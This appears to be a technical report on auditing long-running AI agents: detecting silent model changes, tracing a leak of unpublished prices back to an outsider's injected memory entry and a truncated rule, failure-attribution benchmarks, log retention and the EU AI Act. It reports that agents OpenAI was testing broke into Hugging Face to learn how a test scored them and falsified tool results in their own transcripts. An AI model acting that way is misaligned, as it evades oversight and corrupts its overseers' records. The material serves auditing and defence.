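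Some changes in behaviour don't involve the endpoint at all. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced this to three changes in the scaffold and related products:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium.
- On March 26, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
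- On April 16, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. In a later test, performance fell by 3%.

The API was unaffected, so every endpoint test described above could have passed throughout those weeks, even though Claude Code kept forgetting why it had done things.

### Rerunning the agent's own tasks

The builder therefore also needs to test the whole agent by regularly running a fixed set of its real tasks in a sandbox, with saved copies of the workspace files and a dummy mail server. In one task, the agent might receive an email asking for payment to a new account, and the builder would record whether it asks the operator first.

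*AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant that always lists non-stop flights first, as instructed, until an unannounced model update makes it occasionally fail to do so. Ordinary monitoring misses the change because nothing crashes and response times stay normal. Only repeated tests of that instruction would reveal it.

*MOSS* (2026) describes a system for finding errors in search and recommendation results, with a closed model as the judge. To guard against silent changes to that model, the software adds a line to a history file after every run, recording the time, the judge's name, the average and median scores and the share of results that triggered an alert. It then compares these figures with baselines from two earlier periods. An agent's builder could keep a similar file that includes the share of runs in which the agent followed each rule.

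A small test set can suggest a change that didn't happen or miss one that did. Suppose the agent normally follows the payment rule in 95% of runs. Even if nothing has changed, it would break the rule three or more times in about 8% of 20-run tests. If the rate really fell to 85%, the agent would break the rule three times in 20 runs on average, so one such test couldn't reliably distinguish bad luck from a worse agent. Over 100 runs, the same fall would raise the expected number of failures from 5 to 15, which is hard to mistake for chance. If each run takes three requests, testing one rule this way takes 300 requests.

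A builder can combine the two kinds of test by running the cheaper endpoint test every hour and the tasks every week, with an extra round of tasks after each alarm. If the endpoint test raises an alarm and the task results fall the same day, the provider has probably changed something. If only the task results fall, the builder should look first at the scaffold. An auditor who suspects the model in a particular incident still has to investigate that incident.

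A good score on the builder's tasks does not rule out a problem either. OpenAI's evaluations of the flattering version of GPT-4o looked good because no pre-launch test specifically tracked flattery. In the Claude Code case, some of Anthropic's staff were using a different build from the public, and its evaluations did not at first reproduce the faults. The builder's tests should use the same scaffold version as the agent and include long sessions that resume after a pause.

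### Providers that recognise the test

A provider that wanted to hide a change could look for test requests and send them to the old model or return a stored answer. A lone "x" sent every hour is easy to recognise. Mei and colleagues cite work showing that a model's fingerprint can be faked.

Ristea and Mavroudis suggest dividing the test prompts into a public set, which anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set that the auditor changes periodically. If the provider has adapted to the public prompts, their results will look stable while the private ones show a change. They also recommend varying accounts, locations and timing so that the requests resemble normal traffic. But they think no set of prompts can prove a model's identity if the provider has learned to recognise them. Zhu and colleagues use realistic user prompts partly for this reason, but have not tested their method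 against a provider that knows how it works.

A persistent agent already sends nearly identical requests every half hour, so a test task with the same format and access key would be hard to distinguish from real work. This only helps if the test reads like a real email rather than something from a published benchmark.

None of the 2025 incidents above involved deception of this kind, and Anthropic says it never lowers a model's quality because of demand. For most builders, undisclosed maintenance is probably a more common problem than deception, and simple tests can detect much of it. Deception matters more when the provider is a party to a dispute about what its model did.

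### Signed replies and attested hardware

A provider could help settle such a dispute by signing its replies. An ordinary signature would prove that the provider sent a given text, but not which model wrote it, because the provider could sign any model's output.

Hardware attestation can supply that link. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, protected hardware that could also guard a logging gateway. When the system starts, it commits to the weights and the serving configuration, and the hardware produces a report that ties them to a signing key, which the service uses to sign each reply. An auditor can then compare the report for the May payment with the one from the March test without seeing the weights. If the two match, the March finding still applies to the system in use.

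The method requires the provider's cooperation, and the auditor has to trust the provider to set it up correctly. A provider that controlled the whole attestation system could still cheat. In May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis wrote that AI systems did not yet have the key management needed to do this at commercial scale. They therefore presented the method as a direction for high-stakes regulation, not as something a builder could rely on.

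Frequent updates would be a problem even with an honest provider. If one hash covered the weights, the software and the hardware together, the report might change as often as OpenAI's fingerprints did. Separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt and the server software would be more useful, since the auditor could then ignore a change of server and still notice new weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace trust in the hardware, because they let a provider prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that one such system, zkLLM, took several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. That is far too slow for an agent that makes several requests to check its mail. Another approach, TOPLOC, needs much less computing but still requires the provider to take part.

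### When the provider retires a model

A model's name can be misleading even when the provider has announced the change. According to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), DeepSeek planned to send all requests for deepseek-v4-pro to V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, from noon Beijing time on September 14. It would charge Flash's lower price, and a new Pro model had no release date. The article appeared on September 10, around the day Flash came out, which left customers about four days to prepare.

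An agent configured for V4 Pro would keep running after the switch, and its log would keep recording the old name as the requested model. The model name in the response might reveal the change if DeepSeek updated it. Otherwise, the clearest trace might be the smaller bill. If a provider instead returns an error for a retired name, the agent stops or the scaffold switches to its fallback model. This is less convenient for the operator but leaves a visible break in the log.

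Before a retirement date, the builder should run the full set of tasks on both the old and the new model and store the replies. *AI Assurance* warns that changing the model and the prompts at the same time carries the highest risk, because nobody can then tell which change caused a difference. The builder should therefore switch the model first, keep AGENTS.md and the other instruction files unchanged, and adjust them only after comparing the results. Four days is enough for this if the tasks already exist. A builder who starts writing them after the switch will have no replies from the old model for comparison.

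## Finding the cause of a failure from the logs

In an invented example, a small manufacturer's agent answers mail and sends out price lists. A rule in AGENTS.md allows it to send price lists only to approved customers. On June 12 at 10:31, during a scheduled check, the agent emails the unpublished autumn prices to Berg Trading, which is not an approved customer. The operator finds out a week later. The agent runs on a closed model, and on June 10 the builder's hourly test had raised an alarm that the model's endpoint had changed.

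The investigator starts with the mail provider's copy of the email, which the agent could not have altered. It shows the recipient, the attachment and the time. The investigator writes down one specific act, that the agent sent this file to this address at 10:31, because "the agent leaked prices" could describe several events with different causes.

### Tracing the email backwards

The action record links Berg's address to an entry in the agent's memory, "Copy Berg Trading on new price lists". The write record shows that the agent saved this entry on May 20 after reading an email in which Berg asked to be copied. The stored copy of the June 12 request contains the entry but not the operator's rule. The rule is still in AGENTS.md on disk, but the agent's notes near the top had pushed the file over the scaffold's size limit, so the scaffold cut the end of the file, including the rule, from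 the request.

A reviewer reading forward from May 20 would have had to judge about 3,300 requests, at 144 a day, nearly all of them harmless. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that a failure can be this far from its cause because an agent can fail without raising an error, and the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

### Listing the rival causes

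The investigator now has a plausible story, which is a good time to write down the alternatives.

| Possible cause | What to check | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Messages, approvals and edits made by hand | Nothing mentions Berg |
| Text from outside | The source of the memory entry | An outsider's email supplied the address |
| Scaffold fault | The file on disk against the text sent | The scaffold cut off the rule |
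| Model error | Whether the model had the rule when it acted | Not on June 12, but it did on May 20, when it saved the entry |
| Provider change | Endpoint tests, returned model names, notices | An alarm on June 10, effect unknown |

The records rule out only the operator as a cause. The other four causes could all have contributed: Berg's email supplied the address, the model saved it despite the rule, the scaffold later dropped the rule, and a changed model may have been more likely to act on the entry. Whether Berg meant harm affects who is to blame, but not how the email came about.

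### Why reading the log can't settle it

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone reading a finished transcript cannot tell what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it. They quote an earlier study in which agents often failed to verify results in successful runs too.

A condition present in most failures may be just as common in runs that didn't fail. In a collection of agent safety tests, 84.9% of the unsafe actions came in runs where the attack text arrived in a service's response rather than a local file, but 84.6% of all the test cases delivered the text that way. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the data don't show that either route was riskier.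 Likewise, if the scaffold had been cutting off the price-list rule since early June, the rule would be missing from every request since then, whether or not it led to a leak.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want an experiment behind any claim that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour. The investigator restores the agent to its state just before the act, changes one thing in what it sees, and lets it continue. They distinguish four kinds of change, which in the Berg case would be:

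- **Repairing the fault:** put the missing rule back.
- **Changing the stated source:** keep Berg's words but attribute them to the operator, or the reverse.
- **Substituting neutral text:** replace the memory entry with harmless text of the same length, in case the length of the context matters.
- **Inserting the fault elsewhere:** remove the rule from a request in late May and see whether the agent starts sending price lists to outsiders.

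How often a model corrects a wrong claim can depend heavily on the claim's stated source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study by Chen and colleagues, who moved identical wrong claims from the model's own reasoning into a message from a user, a tool or memory. The models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

### Replaying stored replies

The builder can test part of the Berg case without new replies from the model. The builder reruns the scaffold from saved files, using a small program that supplies the recorded times and answers each call to the provider or a tool with the reply stored in the log. The scaffold should then assemble the same contexts as before, with the same hashes. If the replay again omits the rule from the June 12 request, and raising the size limit restores it, the builder has proved the fault in the scaffold.

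A replay can go wrong if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of a test environment in which tools failed at random. The snapshots left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. In all 24 states they tested, five restored copies behaved identically to one another, but the copies differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. Saving the position fixed every case. An investigator should therefore compare a restored copy with the original run, not just with other copies, before changing anything.

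New replies may not match the logged ones, because a hosted model's output can vary between identical requests even if the provider has changed nothing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a hosted model, and none of four comparable calls reproduced the original reply. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls did. The hosted test was very small, with four calls at a temperature of 1, but other work they cite found that a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical replies either.

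One different reply also changes every request after it. When whole runs were regenerated on the hosted model, 52 of 56 calls no longer followed the original run, so only about one call per run could be compared with the original.

### Changing one input many times

Since the investigator can't regenerate the June 12 reply with certainty, the useful question is how often the agent sends the email under different conditions. Each run starts from the stored request, in a sandbox with a dummy mail server. Suppose 50 runs of each version give these results:

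| | Berg entry present | Berg entry removed |
|---|---|---|
| Rule missing | 41 of 50 sent the prices | 0 of 50 |
| Rule restored | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

With the entry present, restoring the rule lowers the rate of these emails from 82% to 8%, a difference of 74 points (95% confidence interval roughly 61 to 87), so chance is not a reasonable explanation. With the entry removed, the agent sends none of these emails in 50 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Both the entry and the missing rule therefore mattered. Running each version only once could easily have misled the investigator, because about a quarter of such pairs would not show the agent sending the prices without the rule and withholding them with it.

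The same figures say something about the actual email. If p₁ is the rate without the rule and p₀ the rate with it, then at least

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.82 − 0.08) / 0.82 ≈ 90%

of the emails sent without the rule would not have gone out with it. So the missing rule very probably made the difference on June 12, if the model in the test behaves like the model that ran that day.

The altered history also has to match the state of the systems the agent used. If the agent had written to Berg on June 5 promising the new prices, deleting the memory entry but leaving that promise in the mailbox would create a situation that never existed. The investigator would have to restore both the mailbox and the memory to their June 4 state, or accept that the test covers only what the agent read on June 12.

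Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a test of this kind on compaction by Min and colleagues, who rebuilt agent runs at 590 points where the scaffold had compacted the context. From each point, they continued the run three to five times with the new summary and the same number of times with a less compacted history. Min and colleagues didn't measure whether the rebuilt states matched the originals, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no published method that reports such a measurement.

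### Where the closed model stops the inquiry

All 200 runs in the table use the model that the endpoint serves during the investigation. If a real model change caused the June 10 alarm, the investigator can't run the older model to see whether it would have sent the email. Replies stored from the builder's regular tests help only if one of those tests involved a similar request. If the provider has replaced the model since June 12, even the 82% comes from a different model than the one in use that day.

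The May 20 decision to save Berg's request is also hard to explain because the model's original reasoning is hidden. The model may have overlooked the rule, or it may have mistaken Berg for an approved customer. The investigator can measure how often the current model saves the request when the rule is in its context. With an open-weight model, the investigator could at least run this test on the original weights.

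A fair finding would be that the memory entry supplied the address, the missing rule very probably let the email through, and the effect of the provider's change is unknown. The operator can immediately move the rule to the top of the file and delete the memory entry.

### How well automated readers find the step

With thousands of records and no links between them, an investigator may ask a language model to find the error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created a widely used test of this, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ^(i,t) be the same run with agent i's mistake at step t corrected. The mistake is decisive if

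Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the answer. In the Berg case, that would be the May 20 memory write. This answer would fit the definition but omit the truncated file, which is easier to fix than the model's judgment.

Three experts chose the answers by reading the logs, without running the corrected versions. This took 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. A perfect score would therefore mean matching the experts' answers, some of which may be wrong.

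Zhang and colleagues tested three ways for models to find a mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until they found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. *TRAIL* (2025) tested models on 148 traces annotated by people, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

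Newer models do better with the same methods. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the faulty step found that step in 31.5% to 37.5% of the Who&When cases, depending on the model. The paper's own method found it in 48.9% to 52.7% of cases, compared with 39.1% to 43.5% for the best of seven alternatives.

DeFA traces a failure roughly as the investigator traced Berg's address. A model links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used, lists steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and traces where those steps got their information and how later steps used it. It then picks the error whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed. In one example, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and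 step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The table listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the agent at step 16 left it out, so DeFA identified step 16 as the cause, not the retrieval or the final answer.

The links improve accuracy, which fell from 52.7% to 40.2% when Deng and colleagues removed them from the last stage but kept the same candidate steps. On logs of 33 to 130 steps, however, the full method found the exact step only 17.2% of the time. A persistent agent can log far more steps than that in a day.

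DeFA found the step that caused the failure in 80.3% of 300 text cases on Who&When Pro, a newer test, but named the correct type of error in at most 41% of them. Its score for finding the step is much higher than on the original test, mostly because the tests differ. The simplest method, reading the whole log at once, scored 69.7% on Who&When Pro with the same model, against 17.9% on the original test. Each Who&When Pro run contains a single, deliberately inserted error, which makes the right answer more certain but may also make the error easier to spot.

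Automated readers are more useful for suggesting where to look. On the original test, DeFA's answer was within three steps of the experts' in 71.7% of cases, and a person can quickly read the step it names and the three on either side. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a design suited to this. One model builds a graph of the run, and another reads the graph and opens the original log entries as needed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises keeping humans involved in failure attribution. Shah and Kathrotia point out that DeFA has to infer links that lineage records would supply directly, as their own records did in the test with planted faults.

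A high score can also hide missed errors. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) measures localisation on TRAIL as the share of reported errors that match one of the 841 that people had marked. By that measure, a program that reports one error correctly and misses five others gets full marks. People also miss errors, and *AgentCompass* (2025) tests whether its tool for analysing traces from agents in commercial use can find valid errors that TRAIL's annotators overlooked.

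### Outsiders reading OpenAI's logs

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later let three outsiders examine the records: two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about how the three worked and what they may have missed.

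Over six days on OpenAI's premises, the investigators worked with a copy of an unsanctioned message board, where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' full reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. They had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated these from points where an agent had seen the time, for example by running a date command. They checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

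At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI's check suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a text search for the board's address, and the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them. Other investigators can use the same check whenever they have an independent record of some of the agent's actions.

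#### The search tool

Nobody could read all of this in six days, so the investigators built a search tool around GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They described a type of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages, and the model went through every transcript in sections. For each relevant entry it returned an explanation, a category and a rating from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, searched the surrounding transcripts, and wrote a report. The team ran twelve of these searches over the full set. The whole investigation used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

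The tool missed things and sometimes made things up. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. An early search for deception missed that agents had falsified some of the tool results in their own transcripts. A later search for tampering found falsified results in 96 transcripts, about 7%, but still missed a case the investigators knew about, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing happened.

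GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found no sign that it had lied in its analysis but could not rule this out. A builder who audits an agent with the model it runs on has a similar problem, and should at least repeat important searches with a model from another provider.

#### What they could and could not conclude

METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them rather than to steal its answers. The Decoder, reporting on OpenAI's first announcement in July, had said they wanted to steal the answers. The correction came from reading the agents' reasoning and messages, which would not appear in a list of their commands.

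The investigators could not experiment on the model that ran about 95% of the agents, an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. METR's report links the behaviour to the test's many impossible tasks, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. This explanation is plausible because the agents discussed it at length. But the investigators couldn't give the same model solvable tasks and count how often it still cheated, so by Pakhomov and Nijkamp's standard the cause remains untested.

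The agreed scope excluded other questions, including how training had produced the behaviour and whether it was part of a broader pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it limited the report to thirty verbatim extracts of reasoning. METR states that it noted in the report every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

According to The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Its own experience suggests securing three things early: the time of every action, the complete set of transcripts and continued access to the model. Someone investigating an agent built on a closed third-party model usually won't have the model's full reasoning, which METR had, and can query the model only until the provider changes or retires it.

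### When only the text survives

Sometimes an investigator has no log, only a paragraph that someone pasted into a report. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing (IET), a method that hides a signal in the text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote each part.

Each agent has a secret key. Before the model chooses a token, the software shuffles the vocabulary in an order that depends on the key and the preceding tokens. It then slightly raises or lowers each token's score according to a pattern that also comes from the key. To check a text, the auditor computes

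x_j(a) = k_a[π_{a,j}(y_j)]

where y_j is the j-th token, π_{a,j} gives its position in agent a's shuffled vocabulary, and k_a is the adjustment at that position. A high average over a stretch of text points to agent a, and a sudden change in the averages marks the place where another agent took over.

In tests with four to six agents, IET assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The researchers also removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and asked models to find the agent responsible for each failure. The models were right in at most 4.2% of cases without the names and in 21.5% to 24.5% with names recovered by IET, so they were still wrong about three times in four. Heavy rewriting weakens IET's signal, and the method isn't designed to resist attempts to forge or remove that signal. IET also can't show whether an agent followed a rule, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge in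 *Auditable Agents*.

Developers building on a closed model can't use IET as designed, because the adjustment happens on the provider's servers, after the model computes the scores and before a token is chosen. A setting that made fixed words more or less likely would not be enough, since the shuffle changes with every token. In principle, the scaffold could request several versions of each message and send the one that best fits a secret pattern. But that would multiply the cost, and a reply as short as "Tuesday at 10 suits us" has too few words to carry a reliable signal.

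It is simpler for the scaffold to keep the full text of every outgoing message in the protected log. If a suspicious paragraph turns up months later, the builder can search for it there, even if somebody has shortened or reworded it.

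## Retention, privacy and the legal duties to keep logs

In the Berg Trading example, the agent saved Berg's request to memory on May 20, and the operator discovered the leaked prices on June 19. OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep API requests for no more than 30 days. If the agent ran on one of their models, the provider's copy of the May 20 exchange was due for deletion on June 19. After that, the operator's log might be the only record of what the model had received.

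### How long each side keeps its copy

OpenAI stores API data in two forms, abuse-monitoring logs and application state. The logs help OpenAI enforce its usage policies and can contain prompts, replies and the outputs of its classifiers. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default, or longer in some cases, such as when the law requires it. Application state is the data that certain features need to work, such as an earlier response that the scaffold refers to by its identifier.

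Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, but it can keep them longer to comply with the law or enforce its usage policy. The period also differs if the customer has agreed on other terms or uses a service with its own retention settings, such as file storage. Anthropic may therefore keep a request it suspects of misuse after deleting the ordinary requests around it, which would leave an investigator with one exchange and little of its context.

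Some customers have a zero data retention agreement with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company then stores no customer data after it returns the reply, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. It still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. After an incident, those results might show that a classifier flagged a request, but not what the agent had asked.

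These agreements don't cover every product. Anthropic's "Legacy ZDR" excludes Managed Agents, its hosted agent service. Unless the customer hosts the service, it stores session transcripts until the customer deletes them. If a company moved its agent from its own scaffold to the hosted service, Anthropic could go from storing no transcripts to keeping them indefinitely unless the company deleted them.

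Retention requirements also depend on the model. Anthropic requires customers with zero data retention to turn retention on for any workspace that uses a "covered model". IntuitionLabs' *Zero Data Retention for Claude and Anthropic*, a vendor's guide, dates this rule to June 9, 2026, gives the retention period as 30 days and lists Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as covered models. Both models now have newer versions, so builders should check the current list for every model they use, including fallbacks.

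OpenAI still offers approved customers zero data retention for its most advanced models, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*. It has also designed a system, Private Safety Processing, to look for misuse across related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under encryption keys the customer controls.

The table compares these periods with OpenClaw's defaults in July 2026.

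| Data | Who holds it | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, abuse-monitoring logs | Provider | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API, inputs and outputs | Provider | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API under zero retention | Provider | None after the reply, apart from classifier results and the exceptions for law and misuse |
| Managed Agents, session transcripts | Provider | Until the customer deletes them |
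| OpenClaw, dated log files | Operator | 24 hours |
| OpenClaw, flight recorder | Operator | Until a session exceeds 10 mebibytes, when new events replace the oldest |

An operator who never changes OpenClaw's settings could therefore lose the detailed record of a busy session before the provider deletes its copy.

Zero retention by the model provider protects the people whose mail passes through the agent, but it removes an independent check on the log, leaving at most the billing data. It also makes the scaffold's own copy of each request more complete, because a server that stores no conversation can't supply missing context, so the scaffold has to send everything the model needs each time.

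### Getting the provider's copy after an incident

Whether an operator can get the provider's copy depends on the product. For Claude Code and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work), an organisation can retrieve records of its own use through Anthropic's Compliance API. The API captures sessions that ran on users' machines and stores the transcripts for six years by default, but it doesn't capture sessions under zero retention.

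A builder with its own scaffold has fewer options. If the provider stores responses as application state, the builder may be able to download them, as researchers did for all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs described earlier. Abuse-monitoring logs serve the provider's enforcement, so an operator can't count on receiving them. Getting them might require the provider's cooperation or a court order, and either could take longer than 30 days.

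As soon as the operator discovers an incident, it should send the provider the relevant request identifiers and ask the provider to preserve those exchanges. It is safer to download stored responses routinely and compare them with the log while both copies exist.

### Other people's mail

A log detailed enough to answer an auditor's questions from will contain other people's messages. A supplier who emails about a delivery hasn't agreed to have that email copied into an agent's context, its memory files and a log that the operator may keep for years.

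The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company hold personal data only for a specific purpose, and only in the amount and for the time that purpose requires. A person who runs an agent purely for private or household purposes is exempt. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as data the company needs for a legal claim or must keep under another law. The manufacturer could probably keep Berg's email while a dispute over the leaked prices was possible, but it would find it much harder to justify keeping everybody's mail for ten years in case a dispute arose.

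Logs can also protect privacy. Kuehlewind and Birkholz give the example of an assistant that passes its user's address to a delivery company. Without a detailed record, the user can't check what the assistant shared or with whom.

Erasing one message from an agent's history is difficult because the agent copies it. Suppose a supplier's employee mentions an illness in an email and later asks the manufacturer to erase it. The text may be in the mailbox, the daily notes, MEMORY.md, the Git history, the session transcript and a compaction summary. If it was in MEMORY.md for 30 days and the scaffold made 144 requests a day, the scaffold may also have sent it to the provider 4,320 times.

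A log that stores every request in full would then hold 4,320 copies, while one that saves each file version only once might hold a handful. Records of state transfers also help, because they link the email to the summaries and memory entries that came from it. Ash had no such links when it said Alex's name was gone.

### The Warp breach

A detailed log also attracts attackers. Warp makes a development environment in which AI agents write code and run commands. *Взлом подрядчика — и журналы ИИ-агентов Warp под угрозой* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Warp learned on October 23, 2026 that attackers had exploited a vendor in its infrastructure. The attack exposed agents' decision logs and telemetry on how users used the product.

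Bot Mutiny's *Warp Breach Exposes AI Agent Logs, Telemetry* (2026), which relays a report by BleepingComputer, quotes Warp's founder, Zach Lloyd, as estimating that "roughly 1% of Warp users may have been impacted". Warp's website lists at least 800,000 users, so this would be about 8,000 people. Lloyd said that Warp had detected the breach within hours and limited the damage. The breach shows that agent logs can leak through a supplier. Warp didn't name the vendor or clarify whether the exposed data included source code, prompts or credentials, so it is unclear how much harm the leak did.

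Warp may hold a third copy of its customers' agent history, besides the customers' own and the model provider's. It stores transcripts, prompt attachments and uploaded files so that customers can inspect past runs. Enterprise customers can store this data themselves, but they have to configure each type separately. Running the agent's commands on their own machines doesn't move the stored data there. Antipov adds that turning off telemetry doesn't delete all the logs.

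An agent's log can contain API keys if the agent ever opened a file that held one. Bot Mutiny reports that a breach at OpenCode, an AI coding platform, exposed stored API keys belonging to about 1.4% of users, some of whom then faced unauthorised charges of up to $1,700. The recorder should remove passwords and keys before writing a record, because an auditor rarely needs the key itself and can identify it by a label.

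### Encrypting each record separately

Encryption can reduce both the privacy problem and the damage from a breach. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the hashes and basic details, such as the tool's name and the time, in the append-only log. The recorder encrypts the full content of each event and stores it elsewhere. The keys come from one master secret:

K_t = HKDF(master, epoch t)

k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, event i)

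HKDF is a standard function that derives new keys from an existing one and always gives the same result for the same inputs. K_t is the key for a batch of events (an epoch), and k_{t,i} is the key for one event in it. If an auditor needs to see three events out of a thousand, the operator hands over three keys, which can decrypt only those events. The auditor decrypts each event, hashes the text and compares the result with the hash in the log.

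This works only while the operator decides what to disclose. If a court orders the operator to hand over K_t, whoever receives it can derive the key for every event in that batch.

Destroying a key makes the content unreadable without changing the log, so the hash chain stays intact. But deleting k_{t,i} alone is not enough, because anyone with K_t can recompute it. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy K_t or re-encrypt it under another key. By their formula, though, anyone with the master secret can regenerate K_t. An operator who wanted to erase one email would first have to save the other events in the batch under new keys, and then also make sure that the master secret could no longer be used to regenerate K_t. The saved events would still pass verification, because the hashes cover the readable text and not its encrypted form.

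A random, independent key for each record would be simpler. At 144 requests a day, a year of 32-byte keys takes up about 1.7 megabytes, and deleting one key erases one record. The operator has to keep the list of keys off append-only storage and make sure old backups of it expire. Any vendor that stores the encrypted records should also have no access to the list, or a breach like Warp's could expose both.

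Even then, the hash of the deleted text remains. If the text was short and predictable, someone could recover it by hashing guesses until one matches. For example, there are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in seconds. Adding a random value to each record before hashing prevents this, provided the operator destroys the value along with the key. But if another copy of the email turns up later, an auditor can no longer use the hash to confirm that the two match.

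Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details can still be linked to a person. For example, a record that the agent emailed a particular clinic at 09:12 may reveal something about the person even without the email's text.

#### Replacing a record with a marker

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with another way to erase data. Its records store inputs, outputs and tool parameters only as hashes, and any raw text must be kept in a separate system. To erase a record, the operator replaces it with a "tombstone" that keeps the original identifier, time and link to the previous record, and gives the reason for the deletion.

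Replacing a record with a tombstone breaks the hash chain, so the tombstone also stores the original hash, and the program that checks the chain accepts the break. A dishonest operator could therefore replace an embarrassing record with a tombstone, cite a privacy request and still pass the check.

Destroying a key carries the same risk. A builder can limit it by recording each erasure as a new event that names the person who approved it, and by keeping the erasure request in a restricted file. If a record is already part of a dispute, someone other than the operator should hold a copy of the key until the dispute ends.

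### When the EU AI Act applies to an agent

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for "high-risk" systems. Under the Act, the "provider" of an AI system is whoever develops it and puts it on the market or into service, which for an agent usually means the builder. The "deployer" is whoever uses the system in their work, roughly the operator. The company that supplies the language model is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model" and has separate duties.

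An agent isn't high-risk merely because it runs for months or acts without approval. Its intended purpose decides, and Article 6 sets out two routes:

- The agent is a safety component of a product covered by EU safety laws, such as a machine or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess it.
- The agent's purpose is on the list in Annex III, which covers certain uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

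Some agents with a purpose listed in Annex III are exempt, for example because they do only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. The exemption never applies if the agent profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance or reliability.

The manufacturer's agent, which answers mail and sends price lists, would not normally be high-risk. It very likely would be if the operator added a line to AGENTS.md telling it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties, so the operator could take on those duties by adding that line. The legal consequences are less clear if the agent adds the line itself.

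#### What the log has to do

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the builder monitor it after release, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. A record of endpoint tests and returned model names would plausibly serve the first purpose, since a new model behind the same name might amount to a substantial modification.

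Article 12 specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Sharif's compliance checklist wrongly treats these fields as general requirements.

For other systems, the law lets the builder choose the log format. It doesn't explicitly require logs to include full prompts or human approvals, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering. A log might therefore meet the legal minimum without showing whether anyone had approved a particular email.

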